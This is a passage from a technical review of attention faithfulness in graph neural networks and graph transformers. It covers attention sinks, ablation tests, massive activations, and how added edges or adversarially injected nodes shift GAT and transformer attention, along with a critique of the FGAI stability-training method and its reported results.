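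A dot-product score grows with the size of the attended node's key. Suppose every atom in a 23-atom molecule gives one atom a score of 1.2 and all others 0. That atom receives 13% of the attention. If its key doubles in size, its score rises to 2.4 and its share to 33%, which makes it a sink. In GRIT, most entries are already at one of their limits (at least 96% in layers 2 to 10), so a larger key changes little.

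Bismuth confirmed this by multiplying the representation of one random atom. Doubling it made the atom a sink in up to 11.5% of GraphGPS's heads, but in at most 0.2% of GRIT's. Even a 32-fold increase produced a sink in only 1.3% of GRIT's heads.

The main experiment replaced GRIT's score with a dot product and left the rest of the architecture unchanged. The sink rate rose from 0.090 to 0.680 ± 0.098. Removing message passing from GraphGPS left its sink rate about the same, at 0.507 ± 0.159.

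The swap also raised the average prediction error from 0.064 to 0.373, so the sinks might have been a symptom of poor training. To check this, Bismuth compared the two scores in models that had no information about the graph's structure. Their errors were nearly equal (0.542 and 0.543), yet the sink rate was 0.214 ± 0.143 with GRIT's score and 0.532 ± 0.061 with the dot product. This supports the view that the score itself is the main cause, and it gives a fairer estimate of the effect than the jump from 0.090 to 0.680.

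Bismuth added a virtual node to GraphGPS, connected to every atom but representing none, which gave the model an obvious place for spare attention. But this node was the most-attended in only 10% of molecules, and in the rest GraphGPS concentrated its attention on an atom. A user therefore can't spot these attention sinks by looking for a meaningless node, as one can with the opening marker in a language model.

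### Removing attention to the most-attended node

Bismuth tested whether the most-attended node matters in each of 500 test molecules. It identified this node by averaging the attention each node receives over heads and summing the averages over layers. It then set all attention to that node to zero in every layer and measured the model's error. The ablation ratio divides this error by the error after doing the same to a random node, so a ratio of 1 means that the most-attended node matters no more than a random one. A second version of the test also rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1. In the comparison by Di Mauro and colleagues, the first version corresponds to silencing and the second to deletion.

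| Model | Error before removal | Ratio, weights not rescaled | Ratio, weights rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT | 0.064 | 2.06 ± 0.79 | 1.35 ± 0.62 |
| GRIT with dot product | 0.373 | 1.22 ± 0.43 | 1.23 ± 0.46 |
| GRIT score, no graph structure | 0.542 | 1.17 ± 0.07 | 1.25 ± 0.17 |
| Dot product, no graph structure | 0.543 | 1.15 ± 0.12 | 1.14 ± 0.11 |
| GraphGPS | 0.072 | 1.01 ± 0.02 | 1.00 ± 0.01 |
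| GraphGPS, no message passing | 0.200 | 1.11 ± 0.09 | 2.03 ± 2.08 |

The most-attended atom mattered less in GraphGPS than in GRIT, even though it received a larger share of the attention. In the GraphGPS layer with the most sinks, that atom received roughly 30% of the attention, about seven times an equal share. Removing this attention did no more damage than removing the attention to a random atom. In GRIT, the most-attended atom received only about 11%, but removing that attention caused twice as much error as removing the attention to a random atom.

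The GRIT result is less certain. Its interval is 1.27 to 2.85, so the true effect could be modest or very large. With rescaled weights, the interval is 0.73 to 1.97, which includes 1. Some of the original effect may therefore come from the amount of attention removed, because removing an above-average share shrinks the combined message more than removing an average one. The amount removed can't explain the whole effect, though, since GraphGPS lost an even larger share without any extra damage.

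Ratios are also hard to compare between models with different errors. Suppose the error is 0.07 higher after removing the top node than after removing a random one. If the error after removing the random node is 0.07, the ratio is 2, but if it is 0.55, the ratio is 1.13. This may be why the two models without graph structure have nearly the same ratio despite their different sink rates. Those models give no evidence that GRIT's score by itself makes attention more faithful. Comparing GRIT and GraphGPS is more informative because they start with similar errors, but they differ in more than their scores.

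Bismuth reports only ratios, not the errors after removal, so the 1.01 for GraphGPS could mean either that removing either node does almost nothing or that both removals do equal damage. Message passing along the bonds also continues in GraphGPS, so an atom can still influence the prediction after it stops receiving attention. The experiment therefore shows that attention to the top atom was unimportant, not that the atom itself was. Without message passing, the ratio was still only 1.11 in the version that leaves the other weights unchanged.

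The test also uses only one node per molecule and averages over many molecules, so it doesn't establish whether GRIT's second or tenth most-attended atom is in the right place, or whether its attention explains any single prediction.

All of these experiments use molecules, ten-layer models on ZINC, and a single architecture that scores pairs as GRIT does. Bismuth names other architectures and kinds of graph as the next step. Results outside chemistry can differ. *Learning visual representations for compositional analysis of artworks and photographs* (2026) tested a GAT whose nodes are image regions and found that removing the most-attended regions first reduced the model's confidence much faster than removing regions at random, while removing the least-attended ones first reduced it more slowly. That model is not a graph transformer, so we can't tell from this result how common useless high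 weights are in graph transformers on images or social networks.

### Massive activations

Sinks in language models often occur together with massive activations, which are extreme values in a few entries of a token's internal representation (*When Graph Tokens Sink*, 2026). In *Massive Activations in Graph Neural Networks*, Bini, Marchand-Maillet and Sorbi (2024) looked for them in three graph transformers that also compute a representation for each edge. An existing definition calls an activation massive if it is more than 1,000 times the median of its layer. Bini and colleagues also compared each trained model with an untrained copy and found extreme values that appeared during training.

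Bini and colleagues propose using massive activations to identify important edges, with large values marking the unimportant ones. Unlike attention weights, these activations can exceed 1. In ZINC, they occurred on single and double bonds but not on triple bonds, which make up 0.26% of edges. Bini and colleagues argue that rare bonds carry more information, and that the model preserves the informative bonds by placing extreme values on common ones.

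Bini and colleagues tested this by adding a dummy node to each molecule, with chemically meaningless edges to and from every atom. After retraining, the massive activations moved to the dummy edges. This fits their idea, but the dummy edges were also common, since a molecule with 23 atoms gets 23 in each direction. The experiment therefore does not fully separate the effect of an edge being uninformative from the effect of it being frequent. An edge can also be rare without affecting a prediction, and they did not remove edges to see which ones the predictions depended on.

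Adding explicit bias terms to the attention layers made the massive activations much smaller. This suggests that the models had used them partly as constants, as earlier researchers suspected for language models. Test loss rose in five of nine combinations of model and dataset, fell in three, and stayed the same in one. In the worst case, it rose from 0.13 to 0.31.

A node with large activations does not necessarily receive much attention. In GRIT, the squared length of the largest node representation grew across the layers from 2.4 to 4.8 times the squared average, but attention sinks remained rare. Massive activations and attention weights therefore need separate tests.

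### Letting a head pass on less

Liu, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity-Controlled Global Attention for Graph Transformers*, addressed the underlying constraint that a softmax has to give out all its attention. They added a gate to GraphGPS that multiplies each entry of a head's output by a number between 0 and 1:

$$\text{output} = (AV)\odot g, \qquad g = \text{sigmoid}(HW + b)$$

Here $A$ holds the attention weights, $V$ the value vectors and $H$ the node representations, while $W$ and $b$ are learned. If a gate is close to zero, the head passes on almost nothing in that entry, whatever its attention weights are. The change reduced the average error on ZINC from 0.070 to 0.059.

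The gate changes what an attention weight means, although Liu and colleagues did not test explanations. If an atom has a weight of 0.7 and the gate for some entry is 0.05, only 0.035 times the atom's value reaches the output in that entry. An atom with a weight of 0.1 and a gate of 0.9 contributes more, at 0.09 times its value. On ZINC, 12.3% of gate values were below 0.1 and 8.7% were above 0.9. The gates differ between heads, entries and receiving nodes, so averaging attention over heads can fully count heads that pass on very little. An explanation for such a model should include the gates as well as the weights.

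The gated model's weights were also more evenly spread, which Liu and colleagues measured by entropy (higher when attention is less concentrated). In the tenth layer, entropy was 1.72 without the gate and 2.61 with it, equivalent to equal attention over about 6 and 14 nodes respectively. A head that can close its gate relies less on concentrating attention on a sink, but its weights then single out fewer nodes.

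Liu and colleagues justified the gate partly by arguing that graphs, unlike sentences, have no natural place for surplus attention because all nodes start out equivalent. Bismuth's results contradict this for molecules, where atoms differ in type and position and the ungated GraphGPS formed attention sinks. In Liu and colleagues' own ungated model, entropy also fell from 2.84 in the first layer to 1.72 in the tenth, which shows attention concentrating on fewer nodes. They did not report sink rates or remove attention to individual nodes, so it is still untested whether the remaining high weights in a gated model identify atoms that matter.

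## What added edges and nodes do to attention weights

A node's attention weights sum to 1, so when it gains a neighbour, the weights on its existing neighbours fall even if the model scores those neighbours exactly as before. An added edge can also change the scores, which may change how the neighbours rank by weight.

### Dilution

Take the scores 2, 1 and 0 from earlier, which give weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. A new neighbour arrives with a score of 3. Its exponential is 20.1, compared with 11.1 for the other three together, so it gets a weight of 0.644 and leaves 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032. In general, if the newcomer gets a weight of $\beta$, every old weight shrinks by the same factor:

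$$\alpha'_{ij} = (1-\beta)\,\alpha_{ij}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\exp(e_{i,\text{new}})}{\exp(e_{i,\text{new}}) + \sum_{k}\exp(e_{ik})}$$

The old neighbours' attention weights keep their order and ratios. The top three still changes, because the new neighbour ranks first and the neighbour with score 0 drops out.

Adding a neighbour changes attention weights most at nodes that have few neighbours. If all the existing neighbours have a score of 0, a new one with a score of 3 receives 83% of the attention when there are four existing neighbours, but only 17% when there are a hundred.

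Before the nonlinear function is applied, the output changes by $\beta$ times the difference between the new neighbor's vector and the old weighted sum. If a robotics paper cites one more robotics paper similar to those it already cites, the weights can change a lot while the output hardly changes.

### Changes of order

In the first layer of a GAT or GATv2, the attention score for a pair of nodes depends only on their input features. Adding an edge does not change those features, so a node's existing neighbours keep the same ranking by attention weight.

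From the second layer on, attention scores depend on representations that earlier layers computed from each node's neighbours. Suppose paper A attends to B and C with second-layer scores of 1.0 and 0.8, and someone adds a citation to B's reference list. This changes B's representation, and A's score for B might fall to 0.5. A would then rank C above B, even though A's own edges haven't changed. In layer $\ell$, a new edge into a node can change the weights of nodes up to $\ell - 1$ steps away.

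In a graph transformer with unrestricted attention, a new node adds a term to every softmax. A new edge adds no terms but affects attention through the structural information that designers add to the model. For example, El and colleagues used a bias equal to 1 divided by the shortest path length. Adding an edge between two nodes that were four steps apart raises their bias from 0.25 to 1, which multiplies the exponential of their score by 2.1. The new edge may also bring other pairs closer together.

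Laplacian eigenvectors spread the effect further. For four nodes in a line, the first informative eigenvector of the unnormalised Laplacian gives the positions 0.65, 0.27, −0.27 and −0.65. Adding an edge between the first and third nodes changes these to 0.41, 0.41, 0 and −0.82. All four positions change, including those of the second and fourth nodes, which the new edge does not touch. Since the model adds these positions to the input features, even first-layer attention scores can change, and so can the order in which they rank a node's existing neighbours.

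### One ranking for the whole graph

A GAT is open to a single disruptive newcomer because of the limit that Brody and colleagues found in its score. Their proof splits the learned vector $a$ into two halves, one for each node:

$$e_{ij} = \text{LeakyReLU}\big(a_1^{\top} W h_i + a_2^{\top} W h_j\big)$$

The first term is the same for all neighbours of node $i$, and LeakyReLU and softmax both preserve order. The neighbours' attention weights are therefore ordered by $s_j = a_2^{\top} W h_j$, which does not depend on $i$, so each head has one ranking of all the nodes in the graph that applies in every neighbourhood.

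The attending node's own term changes how uneven the weights are, but not their order. Suppose three neighbours have $s_j$ values of 2, 1 and 0. If the attending node's term is 0, the weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the term is −3, the raw scores are −1, −2 and −3, LeakyReLU multiplies them by 0.2, and the weights flatten to 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27. A new neighbour with $s_j = 3$ gets the largest weight in both cases, 0.64 when the term is 0 and 0.33 when it is −3.

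An added node whose $s_j$ is higher than every other node's therefore receives the largest attention weight in every neighbourhood it joins in that head. An attacker needs to find only one set of features that produces such an $s_j$. Other heads have their own rankings, so the added node may rank first in some and not in others. In later layers, if an edge changes the $s_j$ of an existing node, that node moves up or down in the ranking for all the nodes that attend to it.

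The same property means that no added edge can reverse the first-layer ranking of two existing nodes in any neighbourhood. This kind of stability is poor evidence for an explanation, because the ranking would be the same even if the first node were relevant to only half of its neighbours.

Brody and colleagues illustrated the limit with an artificial lookup task in which each query node has to find the one key node with the same letter and report its number. In a graph with ten queries and ten keys, a one-head GAT put most of every query's attention on the eighth key. It failed to fit even the training data. A GAT with eight heads fitted the training data but did poorly on the test data. GATv2 solved the task perfectly with one head and as many as 100 keys. In GATv2, an added node can receive the most attention in one neighbourhood and the least in another, although training may still produce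 a single ranking if the data favour one.

### Training on graphs with false edges

To test robustness, Brody and colleagues added random edges between unconnected nodes in two large benchmark graphs. The number of false edges was $p$ times the number of real ones, with the noise ratio $p$ between 0 and 1. They trained each model on the noisy graph and averaged test accuracy over ten runs. Accuracy fell for all the models as $p$ rose, but more slowly for GATv2 than for GAT.

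"How Attentive Are Graph Attention Networks?" suggests that GATv2 can learn to give false edges small weights, while GAT cannot because it scores the two ends of an edge separately. This is consistent with GAT's scoring formula. If a false edge joins a physics paper to a popular biology paper, a GAT head can rank the biology paper lower for the physics paper only by also ranking it lower for other biology papers.

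The experiment measured accuracy, though, so it doesn't show how the models distributed their attention weights. The models also saw the false edges during training and could adapt to them, whereas a finished model has no such chance when a user adds an edge to its input.

### Attacks on trained models

Hu and colleagues tested that situation in a 2025 *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* paper. They wanted to motivate FGAI, a training method that penalises unstable attention, but they also measured what happens to unmodified models. The results below come from their 2024 preprint.

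The experiment added 20 new nodes to the graph and connected them with random edges, with a reported edge budget of 20. It then used projected gradient descent to choose the new nodes' features, repeatedly adjusting them to disrupt the model as much as possible while keeping them within a limit. Because the features are as harmful as the method can make them, the experiment shows what an attack can do rather than what ordinary changes to a graph would do.

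The models were GAT, GATv2 and a graph transformer with Laplacian eigenvectors. The attention vector has one entry per edge, so this transformer attends only along the graph's edges, not to every node. In two of the datasets, edges connect Amazon products that customers bought together. In two others, they connect researchers who wrote papers together, and ogbn-arXiv is a large citation network. The table gives the micro-averaged F1 (here, the share of test nodes classified correctly) before and after the attack. All rows except the last are averages over five random seeds.

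| Dataset | GAT | GATv2 | Graph transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon-Photo | 0.82 → 0.24 | 0.80 → 0.37 | 0.85 → 0.81 |
| Amazon-CS | 0.77 → 0.37 | 0.74 → 0.38 | 0.86 → 0.83 |
| Coauthor-CS | 0.90 → 0.63 | 0.90 → 0.66 | 0.90 → 0.87 |
| Coauthor-Physics | 0.95 → 0.73 | 0.94 → 0.72 | 0.94 → 0.92 |
| ogbn-arXiv | 0.68 → 0.07 | 0.61 → 0.55 | out of memory |

GATv2 did little better than GAT on most of these datasets, but it was far more robust on ogbn-arXiv. It was also far more robust when predicting missing links in three citation networks, where the attack lowered GAT's AUC by 0.06 to 0.13 and GATv2's by 0.005 to 0.08.

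The drops in the table are too large for the attack as described. A GAT's prediction for a node can change only if the graph changes within as many steps of that node as the model has layers. Hu and colleagues describe the models for Amazon-Photo and Coauthor-CS as having one layer, which may mean one hidden layer plus an output layer. On Amazon-Photo, the drop from 0.82 to 0.24 means about 3,600 fewer correct answers among 6,120 test nodes. The average product has about 31 neighbours, so 20 random edges would reach 20 existing nodes through one layer and about 640 through two. If the budget was 20 edges for each new node, the resulting 400 edges could reach most of that graph through two layers. But on Coauthor-CS, even 400 edges would reach at most about 22% of the nodes on average, and F1 fell by 27 points. Either the models had more than two layers or the attack was larger than 400 edges,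 so the table is weak evidence about how small an attack can break a GAT.

The transformer may be robust because it depends less on its edges in general. On the original Amazon-Photo graph, deleting the edges with the most attention hurt it much less than it hurt the GAT. A residual connection would have this effect, since an added neighbour can dilute the other neighbours' messages but not the copy of the node's own representation that the model adds afterwards.

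### How far the weights and outputs moved

Hu and colleagues measured the change in attention with g-JSD, a graph version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let $w$ and $\tilde w$ be the attention vectors over all edges before and after the attack, and let $\bar w$ be their average. Then

$$\text{g-JSD} = \frac{1}{2|E|}\Big(KL(w\,\|\,\bar w) + KL(\tilde w\,\|\,\bar w)\Big), \qquad KL(w\,\|\,\bar w) = \sum_i w_i \log\frac{w_i}{\bar w_i}$$

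where $|E|$ is the number of edges. The result is 0 if no weight changes. On Amazon-Photo it was $6.7 \times 10^{-7}$ for GAT and $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ for the transformer.

These values look negligible mainly because they are divided by 119,043 edges. Without that division, they are 0.079 and 0.027. If the weights were first rescaled to sum to 1 over the whole graph, the largest possible value is $\ln 2$, or 0.69, so GAT's attention changed by 11% of the maximum and the transformer's by 4%. Across the datasets, the range was 7–27% for GAT and 3–10% for the transformer. If instead the weights summed to 1 at each node, a single node could contribute more than 0.079 by switching its attention completely. The definition does not specify whether the weights are rescaled, or how to treat an edge that exists only after the attack.

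A divergence also doesn't measure changes in the neighbours' order, which a reader of an explanation would notice. In the softmax example, the divergence is 0.30 if the new neighbour's earlier weight counts as 0, though the three old neighbours keep their order. If a node's weights change from 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24 to 0.24, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.26, the first and last neighbours swap places, but the divergence is only 0.0004.

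For the change in the model's output, Hu and colleagues used g-TVD, based on the total variation distance:

$$\text{g-TVD} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |y_i - \tilde y_i|$$

Here $N$ is the number of nodes, and $y_i$ and $\tilde y_i$ are the outputs for node $i$ before and after. The reported values for GAT include 7.4 on Amazon-Photo and 57 on ogbn-arXiv. This average could not exceed 1 if the outputs were probabilities, so the outputs must be on another scale, perhaps raw class scores.

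Comparing models by their raw attention scores is unreliable, because large scores can change a lot without changing a model's predictions. On Coauthor-CS, the transformer had a g-TVD of 12.8 and GAT had 5.1, but the transformer lost only 3 points of F1 while GAT lost 27.

### Deleting edges before and after the attack

The remaining measure, F-slope, is a deletion test. It ranks all the edges in the graph by attention weight and deletes a fraction $r$ of them, from the top for $F^+$ or from the bottom for $F^-$. Let $T$ be the set of nodes that the model classifies correctly, $M_r^{\pm}$ the edges to delete, and $\hat y_i^{\,1-M_r^{\pm}}$ the prediction for node $i$ without them. The share of nodes that are still correct is

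$$F^{\pm}_{\text{acc}}(r) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T} \mathbb{1}\big(\hat y_i^{\,1-M_r^{\pm}} = y_i\big)$$

Hu and colleagues computed this for $r$ from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1 and fitted a straight line. If attention marks the edges that matter, accuracy should fall steeply for $F^+$ and slowly for $F^-$. The slopes are normally negative, but the preprint's table gives their absolute values and flags those that were positive, so a large value can mean that accuracy rose.

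On the original Amazon-Photo graph, GAT's slopes were −1.28 for $F^+$ and −0.38 for $F^-$. After the attack, the $F^-$ slope turned positive for both GAT (1.06) and GATv2 (0.08). Hu and colleagues call this a complete loss of interpretability.

Another reading of the positive slope is that deleting low-attention edges corrected some of the errors the attack had caused, since the share of correct nodes can rise only if $T$ includes nodes that the attack has already pushed into the wrong class. Either the harmful edges ranked low, or the deletions cut the routes by which their influence spread. In the first case, attention did miss what was driving the errors, and the new neighbors did their damage through the vectors they sent rather than through large weights. In the second, the result doesn't show whether attention ranked the new neighbors correctly.

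The transformer's results are more informative because most of its predictions survived the attack. On Amazon-Photo, the absolute slopes were 0.36 for $F^+$ and 0.03 for $F^-$ before the attack, and 0.30 and 0.28 after it. F1 fell by only four points, but the ranking largely stopped separating edges that mattered from edges that did not. The separation held up better on other datasets, such as Amazon-CS, where the slopes after the attack were 0.52 and 0.15.

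F-slope also needs a baseline of uniform weights. Uniform weights are larger at nodes with few neighbours, so ranking edges across the whole graph would put those nodes' edges at the top. Deleting these edges removes most of the nodes' information, so $F^+$ could be steeper than $F^-$ even if the model had learned nothing about which neighbours matter.

Hu and colleagues also write that GATv2 gains robustness but loses GAT's interpretability. Their slopes don't support this. On the original graphs, GATv2's $F^+$ slope was steeper than GAT's on three of the four datasets in the table, although slopes from different models are hard to compare.

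### When a changed explanation is the right one

An attack that cuts a GAT's accuracy from 82% to 24% has changed the model's predictions for most nodes, so the change in its attention weights is not by itself evidence that they are unfaithful.

Agarwal and colleagues' definition of instability considers only nodes whose predicted class stays the same. This is a natural correction and it helps, but it does not fully solve the problem. Suppose the class depends on one entry of the vectors that the neighbours send, and the model predicts "robotics" when the weighted total of that entry is positive. The three old neighbours each send 1, so the total is 1. The new neighbour from the softmax example is then added and gets a weight of 0.644, which makes it the top-ranked neighbour whatever it sends.

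| Newcomer sends | Total after it arrives | Total if its message is silenced |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.29 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

If the added neighbor sends −1, the prediction flips, and an explanation that ranks this neighbor first is right. If it sends 1, the prediction stays exactly the same, but the neighbor now supplies 64% of the total, so ranking it first is right again. If it sends 0, the class is still "robotics", and the neighbor has the highest weight even though its message contributes nothing. The new ranking is misleading only in this third case, but the predicted class is the same as in the second, so it can't be used to tell the two apart.

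Setting the added node's message to zero while keeping the attention weights fixed distinguishes the two cases. Deleting the edge gives a different result for the added node that sends 0, because the other weights rise to their original values and the weighted sum returns to 1. That node did affect the output by reducing the other weights, but its message was not a reason for the prediction.

*How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?* (2024) uses a related check, counterfactual fidelity, which tests whether perturbing the explanation changes the prediction. It finds low counterfactual fidelity in conventionally built GNNs that are designed to explain themselves.

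A useful experiment on added edges would group nodes by whether their class and probability changed, then mask each node's old and new top-ranked neighbours separately in the altered graph. If masking the new one affects the prediction more, the change in weights reflects a change in which neighbour the model relies on. A further step would separate dilution, where the added neighbours take a share $\beta$ of the attention, from changes in the attention scores themselves. Dividing the old neighbours' weights by $1-\beta$ undoes the dilution, and in the first layer of a GAT this should restore the original weights exactly. Any difference that remains in a later layer comes from changed scores.

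Hu and colleagues report measures averaged over all nodes, which cannot make these distinctions. Features chosen to disrupt predictions also leave fewer nodes with unchanged predictions to study. Attacks designed to change an explanation while holding the prediction fixed avoid that problem, but researchers still need the silencing test to show which explanation is faithful.

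## Training attention to stay stable with FGAI

Faithful Graph Attention-based Interpretation (FGAI) is a training method that replaces a model's attention weights with new ones meant to change less when someone alters the graph. The new weights are also meant to keep the same highest-ranked neighbours and leave the model's predictions nearly unchanged. Hu and colleagues developed FGAI in response to the attacks described above and present its weights as a more faithful explanation than ordinary attention.

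### An earlier method for text

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022) had already proposed most of the approach for text classifiers in *SEAT*. In their opening example, an ordinary attention model rates the sentence "This film is just plain horrible" as negative with 99.9% confidence. Replacing "film" with "movie" and "horrible" with "terrible" changes the model's rating to positive, with 59.2% confidence. With SEAT, the rating stays negative at 98.9%, and the attention weights barely change.

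SEAT aims to keep predictions close to the original model's, keep a similar set of top-ranked words, and give the same predictions when the weights change slightly. Hu, Liu and colleagues tested it with recurrent networks and BERT on four datasets. When they replaced one word in film reviews with a close synonym, the divergence between BERT's old and new weights was 0.315 with ordinary attention and 0.0000016 with SEAT. F1 was nearly the same, at 0.912 and 0.907.

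In the deletion test on the same dataset, the score for removing the top-ranked words rose from 0.003 to 0.497. This is evidence against the possibility that the divergence is so small because the weights don't depend on the words at all.

### The four conditions

FGAI keeps SEAT's three conditions and adds one for the stability of the ranking. Let $w$ be the original attention weights, $\tilde w$ the new ones, and $y(w)$ the prediction that a set of weights produces:

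1. Similar ranking: $V_{k_1}(\tilde w, w) \geq \beta_1$
2. Stable ranking: $V_{k_2}(\tilde w, \tilde w + \rho) \geq \beta_2$ for every $\lVert\rho\rVert \leq R_1$
3. Similar prediction: $D(y(\tilde w), y(w)) \leq \alpha_1$
4. Stable prediction: $D(y(\tilde w), y(\tilde w + \delta)) \leq \alpha_2$ for every $\lVert\delta\rVert \leq R_2$

$D$ is a distance between predictions, and $\rho$ and $\delta$ are small changes to the weights, of size at most $R_1$ and $R_2$. $V_k$ is the top-k overlap, the share of the $k$ largest entries that two sets of weights have in common. For example, four neighbours might have weights of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, which retraining changes to 0.35, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.20. The top two were the first and second neighbours and are now the first and third, so the overlap for $k = 2$ is 0.5.

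The conditions on predictions are necessary because the weights can change size without changing rank. In an example from Hu and colleagues, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.9, 0.051 and 0.049. The order is the same, but the output could be very different.

### A loss in place of the overlap

Gradient descent cannot maximise the overlap directly. Small changes to the weights leave the overlap exactly the same until two entries swap places, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. FGAI therefore uses the same substitute as SEAT, which adds up the changes in the weights that either ranking places in its top $k$:

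$$\mathcal{L}_k(w,\tilde w) = \frac{1}{2k}\Big(\sum_{i \in T_k(w)} |w_i - \tilde w_i| + \sum_{i \in T_k(\tilde w)} |w_i - \tilde w_i|\Big)$$

Here $T_k(w)$ is the set of the $k$ largest entries of $w$. In the example with four neighbours, the first sum is 0.05 + 0.15 and the second is 0.05 + 0.10, which gives a loss of 0.09.

If the loss is zero, the overlap is perfect, but a higher loss does not always mean a lower overlap. Changing the weights from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.9, 0.051 and 0.049 gives a loss of 0.32, yet the overlap for $k = 2$ stays at 1. Changing them from 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24 to 0.24, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.26 gives a loss of only 0.02, yet the top neighbour changes, so the overlap for $k = 1$ is zero. The loss is therefore least sensitive to reordering when the weights are nearly uniform, as they often are in a GAT.

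The full objective has one term for each condition:

$$\min_{\tilde w}\ D(y(\tilde w), y(w)) + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{k_1}(w,\tilde w) + \lambda_2 \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \leq R} D(y(\tilde w), y(\tilde w+\delta)) + \lambda_3 \max_{\lVert\rho\rVert \leq R} \mathcal{L}_{k_2}(\tilde w, \tilde w+\rho)$$

Training averages this over the nodes, and the $\lambda$ values weight the terms. An earlier formula in the preprint requires the maximum overlap over all perturbations to be at least $\beta_2$. This always holds because a zero perturbation gives an overlap of 1, so the formula should use the minimum. The final objective is correct on this point because it looks for the largest loss.

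More seriously, the last term as printed cannot make the ranking more stable. The difference between $\tilde w$ and $\tilde w + \rho$ is just $\rho$, so the loss depends on $\tilde w$ only through which entries are in the top $k$. Hu and colleagues measure the size of $\rho$ by summing its absolute entries. One way to get the largest loss is then to add all of $R$ to the largest weight, which stays in the top $k$. Each sum equals $R$, so the largest loss is $R/k$ whatever the weights are, and training cannot reduce it.

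Optimising the overlap directly would favour a larger gap between the entries ranked $k$ and $k+1$. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a perturbation has to move the first two weights by at least 0.2 in total before they can swap. A loss that penalised small gaps would therefore come closer to the second condition.

### The training loop

FGAI starts from the original model's attention weights and repeats three steps:

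1. Search for the $\delta$ that changes the prediction most. Each step moves $\delta$ in the direction that increases $D$ and then brings it back within the radius $R$.
2. Search for the $\rho$ that most increases the ranking loss in the same way.
3. Hold both perturbations fixed and take one gradient step that updates the new attention weights to reduce the whole objective.

Ordinary adversarial training has the same structure as FGAI, but it usually perturbs the model's input, while FGAI perturbs the attention weights. *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) lists other methods that perturb node features, edges or hidden layers during training.

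The ranking losses measure how little the old and new rankings overlap, but the printed algorithm puts minus signs in front of their gradients. Following it literally would push the new ranking away from the old one. The minus signs are probably a misprint, because Hu and colleagues report that these losses stayed low during training.

The experiments also define $k$ differently. In the definition it counts the neighbours of a single node, but in the experiments it counts edges across the whole graph and is roughly half their number (600,000 of 1,166,243 on ogbn-arXiv). At that setting, two random rankings would share about half of their top entries. A node with only three neighbours gives each a weight of about a third, so all three are likely to be in the graph's top half whatever their order. The overlap would then stay the same if a different one became the node's top neighbour.

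### Accuracy under attack

Hu and colleagues compared FGAI with two general defences. Layer normalisation rescales each node's representation to a standard mean and spread. Adversarial training exposes the model to harmful perturbations while it learns. The table shows F1 scores from the 2024 preprint before and after the attack described in the previous section.

| Model and dataset | Layer normalisation | Adversarial training | FGAI |
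|---|---|---|---|
| GAT, Amazon-Photo | 0.443 → 0.439 | 0.845 → 0.823 | 0.867 → 0.864 |
| GAT, Amazon-CS | 0.484 → 0.481 | 0.758 → 0.756 | 0.825 → 0.825 |
| GAT, Coauthor-CS | 0.727 → 0.725 | 0.907 → 0.840 | 0.899 → 0.891 |
| GAT, Coauthor-Physics | 0.897 → 0.889 | 0.949 → 0.789 | 0.949 → 0.949 |
| GAT, ogbn-arXiv | 0.073 → 0.073 | 0.683 → 0.674 | 0.676 → 0.676 |
| GATv2, Amazon-Photo | 0.411 → 0.409 | 0.884 → 0.875 | 0.816 → 0.825 |
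| GATv2, Amazon-CS | 0.517 → 0.515 | 0.740 → 0.742 | 0.778 → 0.774 |
| GATv2, Coauthor-CS | 0.743 → 0.741 | 0.904 → 0.851 | 0.904 → 0.898 |
| GATv2, Coauthor-Physics | 0.755 → 0.753 | 0.945 → 0.859 | 0.949 → 0.947 |
| GATv2, ogbn-arXiv | 0.072 → 0.072 | 0.609 → 0.584 | 0.615 → 0.612 |
| Transformer, Amazon-Photo | 0.595 → 0.403 | 0.499 → 0.537 | 0.884 → 0.874 |
| Transformer, Amazon-CS | 0.549 → 0.527 | 0.374 → 0.374 | 0.878 → 0.873 |
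| Transformer, Coauthor-CS | 0.864 → 0.866 | 0.640 → 0.641 | 0.916 → 0.909 |
| Transformer, Coauthor-Physics | 0.760 → 0.760 | 0.883 → 0.883 | 0.942 → 0.938 |

FGAI had the highest F1 after the attack in 13 of the 14 rows. In the remaining row, GATv2 on Amazon-Photo, adversarial training was five points better. Before the attack, adversarial training was also ahead in three other rows, but by less than a point.

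Some of the baselines were so weak that outperforming them means little. With layer normalisation, a GAT scored 0.07 on ogbn-arXiv before any attack, compared with 0.68 for the unmodified model, so it had hardly learned the task. The adversarially trained transformer had probably learned to give every node in Amazon-CS the same label, since it scored 0.374 with almost no variation between runs, and deleting up to half of the graph's edges changed none of its correct predictions.

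Adversarial training was a serious competitor to FGAI on GAT and GATv2, but its results were unreliable. For GAT on Coauthor-CS, its score after the attack was 0.84, with a standard deviation of 0.10 over five runs. That spread would be consistent with one run falling to the unmodified model's 0.63 while the other four stayed near 0.89. FGAI's scores varied by about 0.02 or less in every row that averages several runs.

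On the stability measures, FGAI did not clearly beat the other defences. Its attention had the smallest divergence in six of the 14 rows and tied for the smallest in another, but its outputs changed least in only three. Hu and colleagues say that the defences that beat FGAI on these measures had very low F1 scores. That is true of layer normalisation in most rows, but not of adversarial training on ogbn-arXiv. With the GAT on that dataset, adversarial training matched FGAI's attention divergence and changed the outputs about a third as much (1.1 against 3.3), with nearly the same F1.

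For link prediction, Hu and colleagues compared FGAI only with the unmodified models. The table gives AUC before and after the attack.

| Dataset | GAT | GAT with FGAI | GATv2 | GATv2 with FGAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.850 → 0.786 | 0.836 → 0.811 | 0.868 → 0.832 | 0.874 → 0.859 |
| PubMed | 0.827 → 0.720 | 0.825 → 0.815 | 0.838 → 0.833 | 0.841 → 0.835 |
| Citeseer | 0.842 → 0.712 | 0.835 → 0.787 | 0.830 → 0.754 | 0.818 → 0.787 |

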